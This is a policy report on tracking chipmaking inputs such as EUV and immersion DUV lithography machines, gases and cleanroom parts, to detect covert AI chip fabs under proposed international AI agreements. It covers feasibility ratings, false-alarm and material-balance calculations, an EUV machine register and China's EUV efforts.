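# Tracking the materials, lithography machines and cleanroom parts used to make AI chips

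## What was proposed, and what goes into an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models in data centres, together with the fast memory that its maker attaches to it. Chipmakers produce the processors on discs of silicon in factories called fabs. A fab has to buy many upstream inputs, such as purified silicon, gases, light-sensitive liquids, machines that print patterns, pumps, valves and air filters. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements to restrict the most advanced AI development, and these drafts rely heavily on knowing where the AI chips are. A government that signed such an agreement but meant to cheat could smuggle chips, hide chips it already owned, or make new ones in a covert fab, which is a fab that makes AI chips without the other parties' knowledge. Proposals to track upstream inputs address covert fabs. They are contentious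 because most of these goods are also used for phones, cars, medicine or ordinary industry, so a sale on its own is weak evidence of what the buyer is doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the broadest version of the idea. The report, dated November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025, catalogues ways for countries to check one another's compliance. In one of them, intelligence agencies and an international body would monitor the main inputs to chipmaking, "from raw materials to EUV machines, to clean room components". EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography prints the finest chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A clean room is a hall with filtered air where a chip factory processes its silicon, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

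### The rating and the doubt

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this kind of tracking as "medium" and estimated a lead time of one to three years, including both design and implementation. "High" feasibility means that the world basically knows how to do it already. "Medium" means that it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce within a year. "Low" means that it is politically intractable or technically very hard.

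All of this assumes political will like that of the United States after 9/11, but worldwide. Thousands of people might have to carry out a measure, and Scher and Thiergart treat that as the easy part in their ratings. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. So "medium, one to three years" is a guess about engineering that doesn't allow for a customs service refusing to share its records or a gas supplier going to court.

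Their one reservation about the entry is that it is unclear whether the raw materials are "sufficiently AI-specific" for tracking to make sense. They are much more confident about machines. Elsewhere in the report, they argue that the supply chain is narrow enough for governments to track critical components such as EUV machines, and that this would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They give no view on cleanroom components.

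Several neighbouring entries also bear on covert fabs, and Scher and Thiergart gave most of them better marks:

| Measure | What it would involve | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking raw materials and component parts | Agencies and an international body follow inputs from raw materials to machines | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Chain of custody | Firms document every transfer and storage of components | Medium | 1–3 years |
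| Supply chain registry | Key producers register their facilities with a central verifier | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection of fabs | Inspectors use visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits | High | Under 1 year |
| Multilateral export controls | Members agree which countries need a licence for AI chips and major components | High | Under 2 years |
| Financial intelligence | Analysts follow spending on AI-relevant raw materials, chips and data-centre components | High | Under 1 year |
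| General intelligence gathering | National agencies look for unregistered chip production | High | Under 1 year |

The next entry, on general intelligence gathering, partly undercuts the one on raw materials. In it, Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. If that is right, a worldwide record of etching gas and vacuum pumps would add very little.

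This is somewhat circular, though. A covert fab is hard to build partly because few firms sell the essential machines and governments watch whom they sell to, so it would be somewhat easier to build if governments stopped watching. Scher and Thiergart also note that many other verification methods only work if secret AI chip production is infeasible, so they want governments to start centralising and tracking the supply chain early.

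Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*, but expect it to weaken over time. They argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such a plant is too large and complex to build in hiding, and they expect this to hold for some years. As the amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI system falls, a smaller and simpler plant would be enough, and tracking chip-making equipment would then help. But even a small covert fab would be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that inspectors would have to look for at the same threshold. On their account, the search for hidden computing would fail before the control of fabs does, which is an argument for spending any additional money elsewhere. Of the eight draft proposals they compared, six include tracking of chip production and only two include export controls on fab equipment,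 which seems to reflect the same priorities.

The counterargument is that a fab can keep making chips for many years. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore worry less about the chips a country buys than about its capacity to make them. Their worst case is a country that joins the agreement, builds an AI chip supply chain while a member in good standing, and then withdraws. Scher is also less hesitant about materials in a later paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which lists silicon wafers alongside EUV machines as examples of inputs to restrict.

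### From wafer to AI chip

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, estimated that the supply chains for advanced chips involve more than 1,000 steps across numerous countries. Most of the core process consists of the same few operations, repeated many times.

Chip production starts with the wafer. A supplier melts extremely pure silicon, draws a single large crystal out of the melt, saws the crystal into discs and polishes them. The standard wafer for advanced chips is 300 millimetres across. This stage also requires crucibles, furnaces, saws and polishing fluids.

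The wafer then goes to a fab. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a public database of who supplies what to the chip industry, divides the work there into deposition, photolithography, and etching and cleaning. It also separates the materials used up at each step from the tools, and this distinction matters a great deal for tracking.

In deposition, a machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer, often by letting gases react on its surface. The fab has to buy the deposition machines, the gases, and solid metals that the machines vaporise.

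Lithography puts a pattern on the film. A separate machine first coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it. The lithography machine then projects light onto the resist using a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a developer fluid washes away part of the resist to leave the pattern. EUV machines print the finest patterns. An older method, immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (immersion DUV), shines 193-nanometre light through water and can produce similar patterns if the fab exposes the same layer several times.

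Etching removes the film wherever the resist doesn't cover it. Usually a machine turns a reactive gas into plasma, which removes the exposed material. Acids, solvents and very pure water then clean the wafer. Between rounds, the fab also implants ions in the silicon to change how it conducts, polishes the surface flat and measures the result. It repeats the cycle of film, mask and etch for dozens of layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above.

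The inputs also include everything around the wafer. The air passes through fine filters, robots carry the wafers in sealed boxes, and the machines use vacuum pumps, valves, seals, lasers and mirrors that wear out and need replacing.

When the last layer is finished, testers touch each processor on the wafer with fine probes and record which ones work. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. In packaging, a machine mounts each good processor next to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very dense wiring. After another test, this package is a finished AI chip. Memory makers produce the HBM in their own fabs, using much the same operations. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) treats the processor, the memory and the packaging as separate bottlenecks for China's AI chip ambitions, and considers the processor the hardest to replicate.

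A phone processor goes through nearly all of these steps too, in the same machines. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges the overlap but says the chips themselves are easy to tell apart, because current AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is a reason to monitor the end of the process. Earlier in production, almost the only thing specific to an AI processor is its set of photomasks, which carry the design, and a covert fab might make its own.

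### A fab of fixed size

How much of an input a covert fab would need depends on the fab's size, so this report uses a hypothetical plant, called the example fab. It processes 1,000 300-millimetre wafers a month, or 12,000 a year, at a 5 to 7 nanometre-class process. The nanometre figure is a trade name for a generation of technology and no longer measures anything on the chip. The example fab is small compared with large commercial fabs, which process tens of thousands of wafers a month. All of its figures are assumptions.

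Its output follows from some geometry. A wafer of diameter *d* = 300 mm has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Suppose that a large AI processor has an area *A* of 800 square millimetres. Then 88 of them would fit if nothing went to waste, but rectangles do not tile a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the losses at the rim:

processors per wafer ≈ π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

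With room left for test structures, a wafer holds about 60 processors. The share that work is a guess, because the plant has to run without its suppliers' engineers. If half of them work, the example fab makes 12,000 × 60 × 0.5 = 360,000 good processors a year, or 30,000 a month.

This figure depends most on the share of processors that work. Output drops to 144,000 a year if one in five works and rises to 576,000 if four in five do. A design that joins two large processors in one package would halve the number of AI chips. Each processor also needs memory, which the example fab does not make, before it becomes an AI chip.

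The example fab's yearly output of 360,000 chips would be under 2 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a count by the research institute Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. That output looks larger when compared with the number of chips a violation might require. To show how a state could evade a limit on big data centres, Scher and Thiergart imagine a training run on 100,000 chips, split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They think a state could probably hide every one of those sites if it had the chips. The example fab would make that many in a little over three months, and a plant a tenth of the size would do so in under three years. These estimates ignore chip speed. Processors from the older end of the 5 to 7 nanometre range would each do less work than the Nvidia H100s in that scenario, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

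### Three meanings of "AI-specific"

When Scher and Thiergart ask whether raw materials are AI-specific enough to track, the phrase runs together several properties that can come apart.

One is the *use share*, the fraction of an input's world consumption that ends up in AI chips. This is the most natural reading of the proposal's wording, and it determines how much unrelated trade a tracking scheme would burden. The share is low for almost everything a fab buys, because advanced chips are critical to virtually every sector of the economy, as the Emerging Technology Observatory notes, and many of the chemicals have large markets outside chipmaking.

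Another is the *capability signal*, which is how strongly possession of an input shows that its owner can make advanced chips, whatever the chips are for. An input can have a low use share and still give a very strong signal. EUV machines are the clearest example. They print processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips, so their use share is well below 100%, but nobody buys one except to make advanced chips. An undeclared owner of an EUV machine is therefore preparing to make them, and a plant that can print phone processors of that grade can switch to AI processors by using a different set of masks.

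The use share can mislead in the search for a covert fab, because the search depends on how many undeclared buyers have an innocent reason to want the material. Suppose AI chips take a tenth of a special photoresist, phone and laptop processors take the rest, and all of it goes to 20 fabs that their governments have declared. Suppose AI chips also take a tenth of a cleaning solvent, and the rest goes to thousands of workshops, hospitals and paint factories. An order for the photoresist from a twenty-first address would be alarming, while an order for the solvent from a new address would be routine. The amount the phone industry uses doesn't matter as long as inspectors know where the phone chips are made. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so a list of declared sites would at least be short at that end of the market.

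The reverse can also happen. A material could go mostly into AI chips by weight while thousands of university laboratories bought the remaining few per cent in small bottles. Small orders, at least, would then be a poor sign that the buyer makes AI chips, despite the material's high use share.

Inputs also differ in how easily inspectors can count them. Numbered machines allow *item accounting*, where inspectors track each object and can tell when one is missing. Gas, acid and metal powder need *bulk accounting*, where inspectors measure quantities and can't distinguish small losses from measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines bulk measurement as determining the mass of material such as solids in containers or solutions and powders in tanks. Some fab inputs fall in between. Wafers are discrete objects, but the industry uses millions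 of them. Gas travels in numbered cylinders, but the number doesn't show how much gas is inside.

If the only aim is to find a covert fab, the capability signal and the ease of counting should therefore weigh more than the use share. The use share still matters because it affects how much a scheme would cost and how many industries would lobby against it.

### How many false alarms

A capability signal can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

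odds after a flag = odds before × (share of covert fabs that get the flag ÷ share of innocent buyers that get it)

Suppose an input has 10,000 innocent buyers and one buyer that is a covert fab. Analysts flag every buyer whose orders fit a suspicious pattern, such as large volumes going to a firm with no known products. Suppose also that the pattern fits 90 per cent of covert fabs and 5 per cent of innocent buyers. These numbers are illustrative, and most screening methods are less accurate. A flag multiplies the odds that a buyer is the covert fab by 0.90/0.05 = 18, raising them from 1:10,000 to about 1:556. The analysts would flag about 500 innocent buyers and still have a one in ten chance of missing the covert fab.

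500 false alarms would be manageable if analysts could clear buyers by checking tax records, which would take a small office a few months. But if clearing a buyer requires a visit by foreign inspectors, no government will tolerate the inspections for long.

A more accurate flag would reduce false alarms, but choosing an input with fewer innocent buyers reduces them more reliably. If only 50 innocent firms bought the input, the same flag would produce two or three false alarms, and the analysts could visit every firm flagged. This supports the intuition that rare machines are better targets than common chemicals.

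The other way to improve the odds is to combine inputs. If a buyer raises separate flags on two inputs, each as good as the one above, the odds rise by a factor of 18 × 18 = 324, to about 1 in 31. That holds only if the flags are independent among innocent buyers, and they rarely would be. A university laboratory or solar cell maker that orders one chipmaking gas is quite likely to order another. The catch rate also falls, to 81 per cent, because a covert fab would have to be flagged on both inputs.

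The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that a covert fab exists. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the odds that any given flag is correct are about ten times worse. Second, it assumes that the covert fab's buyers do nothing to avoid the pattern. The opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind is a state with billions to spend, which would learn the pattern and split its orders among front companies.

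### How much can go missing

Screening buyers is of no use if the covert fab never appears as a buyer. It might get its supplies from a declared fab or a chemical plant that quietly passes on part of its stock. To find that, inspectors would need a material balance, which works like a till count at closing time:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − use − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors use the term "material unaccounted for", which the European Nuclear Society defines as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. If the operator were honest and the measurements perfect, this difference would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because scales drift and residues stick to pipes.

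Inspectors need a rule for when a remainder is large enough to act on. Let σ be the standard error of the whole balance, which is the typical size of the remainder when nothing is missing, and assume that errors follow a bell curve. If inspectors want a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time, they must set the alarm at 1.645σ. If they also want to detect a real loss 95 per cent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645σ above the alarm level, or about 3.3σ in total. They will miss smaller losses more than 5 per cent of the time.

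Suppose a supplier handles 100 tonnes of a gas a year and its balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or one tonne. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is 3.3 tonnes. For a supplier of any size with the same percentage error, the threshold is 3.3 per cent of everything that passes through the site. If a covert fab took half a tonne from the first supplier, the alarm would go off about one time in eight, hardly more than the one in twenty at an honest supplier. Theft is even harder to detect when it is spread across several suppliers. A loss of five tonnes from one such supplier would almost certainly show, but if ten suppliers of the same size each lost half a tonne, no single balance would stand out, and adding all ten together would reveal the loss only about half the time.

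Fabs pose a difficulty here that nuclear plants mostly don't. Inspectors can weigh uranium again after it has been processed, but etching gas reacts and leaves through the exhaust. The "use" in the balance is therefore an estimate, based on how many wafers the fab processed and how much gas each wafer should take. Because inspectors don't know the fab's recipes, the operator of a declared fab could overstate its consumption by a few per cent and send the surplus to a covert fab without causing a discrepancy in the balance.

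Item accounting avoids most of this. Numbered machines are counted in whole units, so σ is zero as long as the inspectors have seen every one. Inspectors can also check the seller's records against the buyer's. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, in a process called transit matching. It compares the shipments one site reports with the receipts another reports, and twice a year it sends member states a statement of what did and did not match. The weak points are more ordinary, such as a forged number plate or a machine that its owner falsely recorded as scrapped. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on AI chips would not stand up to a determined adversary, but a lithography machine, unlike a chip, is too large to swap unnoticed.

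## EUV lithography machines

EUV machines are better suited to tracking than any other upstream input because one company makes them and about five chipmakers own most of them. If inspectors couldn't keep a register of these machines, they probably couldn't track gases or valves either.

### How the machine works

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser at molten tin. A generator releases a stream of tiny tin droplets into a vacuum chamber, where the laser fires at them 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma reaches 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). A large curved mirror collects the 13.5-nanometre light that the plasma gives off and focuses it into the rest of the machine.

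Almost every known material absorbs EUV light, as Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute point out. Air would stop it, so it has to travel through a vacuum the whole way. Glass would stop it too, so the machine uses mirrors where older machines use lenses, and even the photomask is a kind of mirror. The light bounces off the mask, and further mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the photoresist on the wafer. The machine prints one small rectangle at a time, moving the wafer between prints, until the wafer is full. In the calculations below, one exposure means one such pass over a whole wafer, for one layer of the chip.

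Chipmakers put up with all this because light of a shorter wavelength prints smaller features. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch manufacturer's annual report for 2025, gives the usual formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and *k*₁ covers other refinements of the process. With *k*₁ at an illustrative 0.32, a standard EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 prints features of 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nanometres. The newer "High NA" model, with an NA of 0.55, prints features of about 8 nanometres. Immersion DUV needs repeated exposures because its wavelength is 14 times as long as EUV's.

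### Why only one company sells them

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It told Reuters that it then spent nearly two decades and billions of euros before its machines produced commercial chips in 2019. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the figures as 17 years and €6 billion.

A rival would have to match ASML's suppliers as well. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and some of the most important come from firms with no obvious substitute. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, which take months to produce, and Cymer in California makes light sources. Even then, the rival would be selling to a few customers who already own working machines. ASML therefore keeps its monopoly because the machines are hard to build and have few buyers, though a state that doesn't need to make a profit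 can ignore the small market.

### Price, output and owners

ASML's most advanced machines are roughly the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. Fedasiuk and Torres give a price range of $150 million to $400 million, depending on the model, and ASML's accounts are consistent with that range. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines in its 2025 sales, including four High NA models. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV system sales of €11.6 billion, an average of about €242 million per machine. The average was nearly the same in the third quarter of 2026, when ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

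ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and it expects its EUV revenue to rise by more than 45 per cent in 2026. That would mean about 70 machines if the average price stayed the same. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028.

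About 300 EUV machines were probably in use at the end of 2025, though this is a rough estimate. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2018. Eight years at the recent rate of 46 a year would give 368, but sales were lower in the early years. Adding 2026 would bring the total to around 370. A register of these machines would therefore have a few hundred entries, compared with tens of millions for AI chips.

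The main owners of EUV machines are the companies that make the most advanced processors and memory. heise online's *Lithography systems* lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among ASML's customers. TSMC and Intel make processors, SK Hynix and Micron make memory, and Samsung makes both. TSMC, which is Taiwanese, makes most of the world's advanced processors. China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, but ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer there.

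Ownership of EUV machines may become more complicated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines in order to get more memory. A register would therefore need separate entries for who paid for a machine, who owns it and who runs it.

### How much of their work is for AI

AI chips' share of EUV machine use is rising so quickly that figures for 2025 are already a poor guide to the current share. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12 per cent of the world's 3 to 5 nanometre processor wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 out of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The other 3 million or so went to phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI derived the supply from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices, and the demand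 from chip sales. The estimate leaves out smaller designers and probably understates Google's and Amazon's use a little.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60 per cent of the wafers TSMC makes on N3, its 3 nanometre-class process, in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Chiam, Xie and Wang work at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of this kind. Part of the jump from 12 per cent comes from definitions, since they count the ordinary processors and networking chips that sit beside AI chips in a data centre, and they look at one process instead of two generations. But most of the leading AI designs are moving to N3 in 2026, where they compete directly with phone chips for wafers.

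Memory needs a separate estimate. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and DRAM makers increasingly use EUV to produce it. Epoch AI found that the same four designers took over 90 per cent of HBM by value in 2025, so HBM is almost entirely an AI product. However, the machines that print it also print memory for phones and laptops.

Chiam and colleagues equate 27,690 million gigabits with about 7 per cent of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand, so HBM must be about 9 per cent of DRAM by capacity. HBM also uses three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM. Its estimated share of DRAM wafers is therefore about 23 per cent at three times the area, or 27 ÷ (27 + 91), and about 28 per cent at four times.

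AI chips' share of all EUV exposures depends on how many exposures each kind of wafer takes. A reasonable guess for 2026 is between a quarter and a half. The share was probably below a fifth in 2024, though the machines were much the same.

The share can change this quickly because it depends on orders, which chipmakers can change. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 N3 phone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, provided that memory and packaging were available. That is almost twice the example fab's yearly output, and TSMC would not have to move any machines.

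### One machine is enough for a covert fab

The capability signal is much steadier, because an EUV machine is only useful for making advanced chips, whatever its owner is printing this year. The few owners that are not commercial fabs, such as research centres, are well known to ASML. Finding no undeclared EUV machine would be weaker evidence than finding one, because Chinese plants already make AI chips without EUV, using immersion DUV machines.

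Suppose the example fab uses EUV for 20 layers. Its 1,000 wafers a month would then need 20,000 exposures. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour and the previous model at 160. If the older one runs 70 per cent of the time in a 30-day month, it manages

160 × 720 × 0.7 ≈ 80,600 exposures

The example fab would use about a quarter of that capacity. This assumes twenty layers, and with fewer the machine would be idle even more of the time. At full use, the machine could process 4,000 wafers a month, enough for 120,000 good processors at the yields assumed earlier. One month's output would therefore more than supply the 100,000-chip training run that Scher and Thiergart imagine.

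The register has to be complete, and inspectors can't rely on samples. If they check a random fraction *f* of all machines and *m* are missing, their chance of finding at least one gap is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. With ten machines missing, checking 26 per cent of the machines gives a 95 per cent chance. With one missing, the chance is *f*, so inspectors would have to check 285 machines out of 300 to have the same chance. But the machines are grouped at a limited number of fabs, so a small team could see every one each year.

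### From the factory to the scrapyard

A register could track a machine using records that mostly already exist for commercial or export reasons. These records are good evidence of the machine's location but weak evidence of what it prints.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show about the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | That a machine exists, its model and date | Anything, since it has not printed yet |
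| Export licence | The buyer, the destination and the stated use | Whether the buyer keeps to that use |
| Installation | The fab, the starting date and that the machine works | Whose designs the fab will print |
| Service visit | That the machine is still there and how heavily it runs | What it printed between visits |
| Remote data | Running hours and number of exposures | Whether a mask carries an AI or a phone processor |
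| Relocation | The old and new address and the time in between | Whether the new site will make the same products |
| Resale | The new owner and its declared business | Whether that business is genuine |
| Scrapping | That the owner has withdrawn the machine | Whether its parts print chips in another machine |

A serial number alone is a weak way to track an EUV machine, because the machine's parts change. ASML upgrades machines in customers' fabs and reports that it reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned from the field and its own factory. After ten years, a machine might have few of its original parts. A register would therefore need to number the large modules as well, especially the light source, the mirror assemblies and the stages that carry the wafer. Otherwise, an owner could keep the frame with the number plate and move the rest out piece by piece.

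Export licences leave another gap because they cover goods that cross a border and would miss a sale from one American fab to another. They also depend on checks afterwards, and IAPS notes that the US Commerce Department, which licenses many of these exports, needs permission from the Chinese authorities to carry out inspections in China. An international register would have to record domestic moves too, and its inspectors would need a right of access that licensing officers don't have.

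Service visits are the most useful record, because technicians already come to maintain the machine and know it. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff on site. EUV machines are more complicated and presumably need at least as much attention. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The new owner of a missing machine would lose this service and have to repair the machine with stolen or copied parts. It might still run long enough to matter, but it would be a poor basis for a fab meant to last ten years.

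Remote data could cover the months between visits. ASML's support engineers already use machine diagnostics, and a tamper-resistant counter could report the number of exposures without revealing anything about the chip design. But as with other bulk accounting, a small diversion would be hard to detect in a large total. A declared fab with 15 of the older machines could do about 1.2 million exposures a month. The 20,000 that the example fab needs would be 1.7 per cent of that, easily lost among test wafers and rejects. A state that controls a declared fab could therefore print secret AI processors there on registered machines. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare masks with designs or monitor what leaves the building, and chipmakers guard both closely.

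Resale and scrapping will matter more as the machines age. About 95 per cent of the systems that ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and 27 of the 327 lithography machines it sold in 2025 were refurbished. These figures cover all its lithography machines, and EUV machines are too new for much of a second-hand market. But if they last as long, the register will have to track some of them after their owners have gone out of business. Banks already auction older chip equipment, according to Reuters, and ASML lithography machines came up for sale on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. Keeping the register accurate is harder during a bankruptcy, because the people who knew where the equipment was have often just lost their jobs.

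### A machine that was never on the register

All this assumes that every EUV machine comes from ASML. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It was generating EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) repeated the report and quoted one China watcher who called it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

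The account comes mostly from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government did not comment. They said former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype was crude and filled nearly a whole factory floor, after attempts to match the size of ASML's machine had failed. Its biggest weakness was the optics, because the team had struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

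How the team obtained parts is the most troubling detail for a register. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. One of the two people and another source said that it also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The older machines were presumably DUV models, since ASML had never sold an EUV machine to China, so even a perfect register of complete EUV machines would not have revealed the project. The government's target was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

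News reports since then point to progress on components but not to a finished machine. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV equipment (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). He gave no date, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). Jo (2026) has a sceptical title, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

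In the same month, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch it on at the fair and seems to measure the power at the plasma, before the collecting mirror loses part of it. Commercial use is three to five years away. For comparison, ASML introduced sources in the 250-watt class in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

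The most recent item, *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (25 November 2026), also on iXBT, reports that another Chinese company, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan (around $7 million) for its own tin-plasma source, mainly from a Singaporean fund. Unlike ASML's design, it uses solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers and an array of small mirrors instead of one large one. The chief executive says the prototype can already be used to inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. If so, this matters for tracking because an EUV light source on its own has innocent buyers, while a complete machine has hardly any.

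### Does a second maker end it?

On one reading of the Chinese project, the register fails as soon as a second manufacturer exists. A count of ASML's machines would no longer set an upper limit on the world's EUV capacity, and the country with the uncounted machines would be one of the two whose compliance matters most. A covert fab could also manage with slower machines than ASML's customers need. To make 20,000 exposures a month while running 70 per cent of the time, a machine needs to process about 40 wafers an hour, a quarter of the speed of ASML's previous model. If speed is proportional to the power of the light, and the older model ran on a 250-watt source, about 60 watts would be enough. That is still at least four times what Langdao claims, but much less than a commercially successful machine would need.

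The project can also be read as showing how much warning there would be. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, and Huawei's recruiters have approached ASML employees since at least 2020. A former head of light source technology at ASML now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. One state institute advertised for lithography researchers on its website. Even if the team meets the official target, it will make its first working chips about three years after first producing EUV light, and a production line will take longer still. ASML took 18 years to get from one milestone to the other, but it had no existing machine to copy.

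Still, the warning came from people who talked and from public traces, and experts misjudged it anyway. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about production machines, but an agreement that relied on such estimates would need to allow for large errors.

The second reading seems better until the end of the decade, though the register would not have warned anyone. The register prevents a state from quietly obtaining an ASML machine, which would save that state most of the work the Shenzhen team has been doing since 2019. That benefit alone would justify the register's low cost.

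Once there is a second maker, the difficulty of tracking EUV machines depends largely on whether it operates openly or in secret. A Chinese company that sold the machines openly could list them in the same register and accept the same inspections, which would make the count complete again. A hidden maker is harder to deal with, because inspectors would have to look for the mirrors, lasers and precision stages that go into a machine. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend extending export controls to vital components for a similar reason, but they give priority to complete machines, since assembling one from smuggled parts is much slower than buying one.

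A register doesn't require an embargo, and the two may work against each other. The Vanguard USA reports that ASML's finance chief thinks the proposed MATCH Act, an American bill to ban the sale and servicing of key chipmaking tools to China, would push China to build its own. If China could buy EUV machines on condition that they stayed on the register, its chipmakers would have less reason to pay for a slower domestic version. Washington would give up its most effective export control, though, and the offer might not be enough, since one person who spoke to Reuters described China's aim as making advanced chips on machines that are "entirely China-made".

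## Older lithography machines and China's advanced chip plants

China makes AI chips without EUV machines. Its largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), prints them with immersion DUV machines. ASML sold most of these machines to China legally, and other fabs use the same models to make chips for cars and household electronics. A covert fab could copy SMIC's approach, so even a complete register of EUV machines would not rule out covert production of AI chips.

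### How several exposures replace one

The Rayleigh criterion limits what a single exposure can print. Immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, and *k*₁ can't fall below 0.25, a physical limit given in SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*. The narrowest possible line is therefore

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The gap next to each line has to be as wide as the line, so the pattern can repeat every 72 nanometres at best. The finest wiring in N5, TSMC's 5 nanometre-class process, repeats every 28 nanometres.

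Multiple patterning gets around this by building one dense pattern from several sparse ones. In the simplest version, the chipmaker puts every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the second set in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of its target, or neighbouring lines will touch and short-circuit.

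Self-aligned patterning needs less precise aim. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin lines where each one stood. If the fab repeats the process, each original ridge produces four lines, and in theory the pattern can repeat every 18 nanometres. SemiAnalysis considers this the economic limit of DUV, and reports that both TSMC and SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way. The lines all run in parallel, though, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into circuits.

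A modern 7 nanometre processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute paper by Fedasiuk and Torres. Without EUV, a fab has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times each. The repeated exposures take time, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs spend 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours on a wafer as TSMC does.

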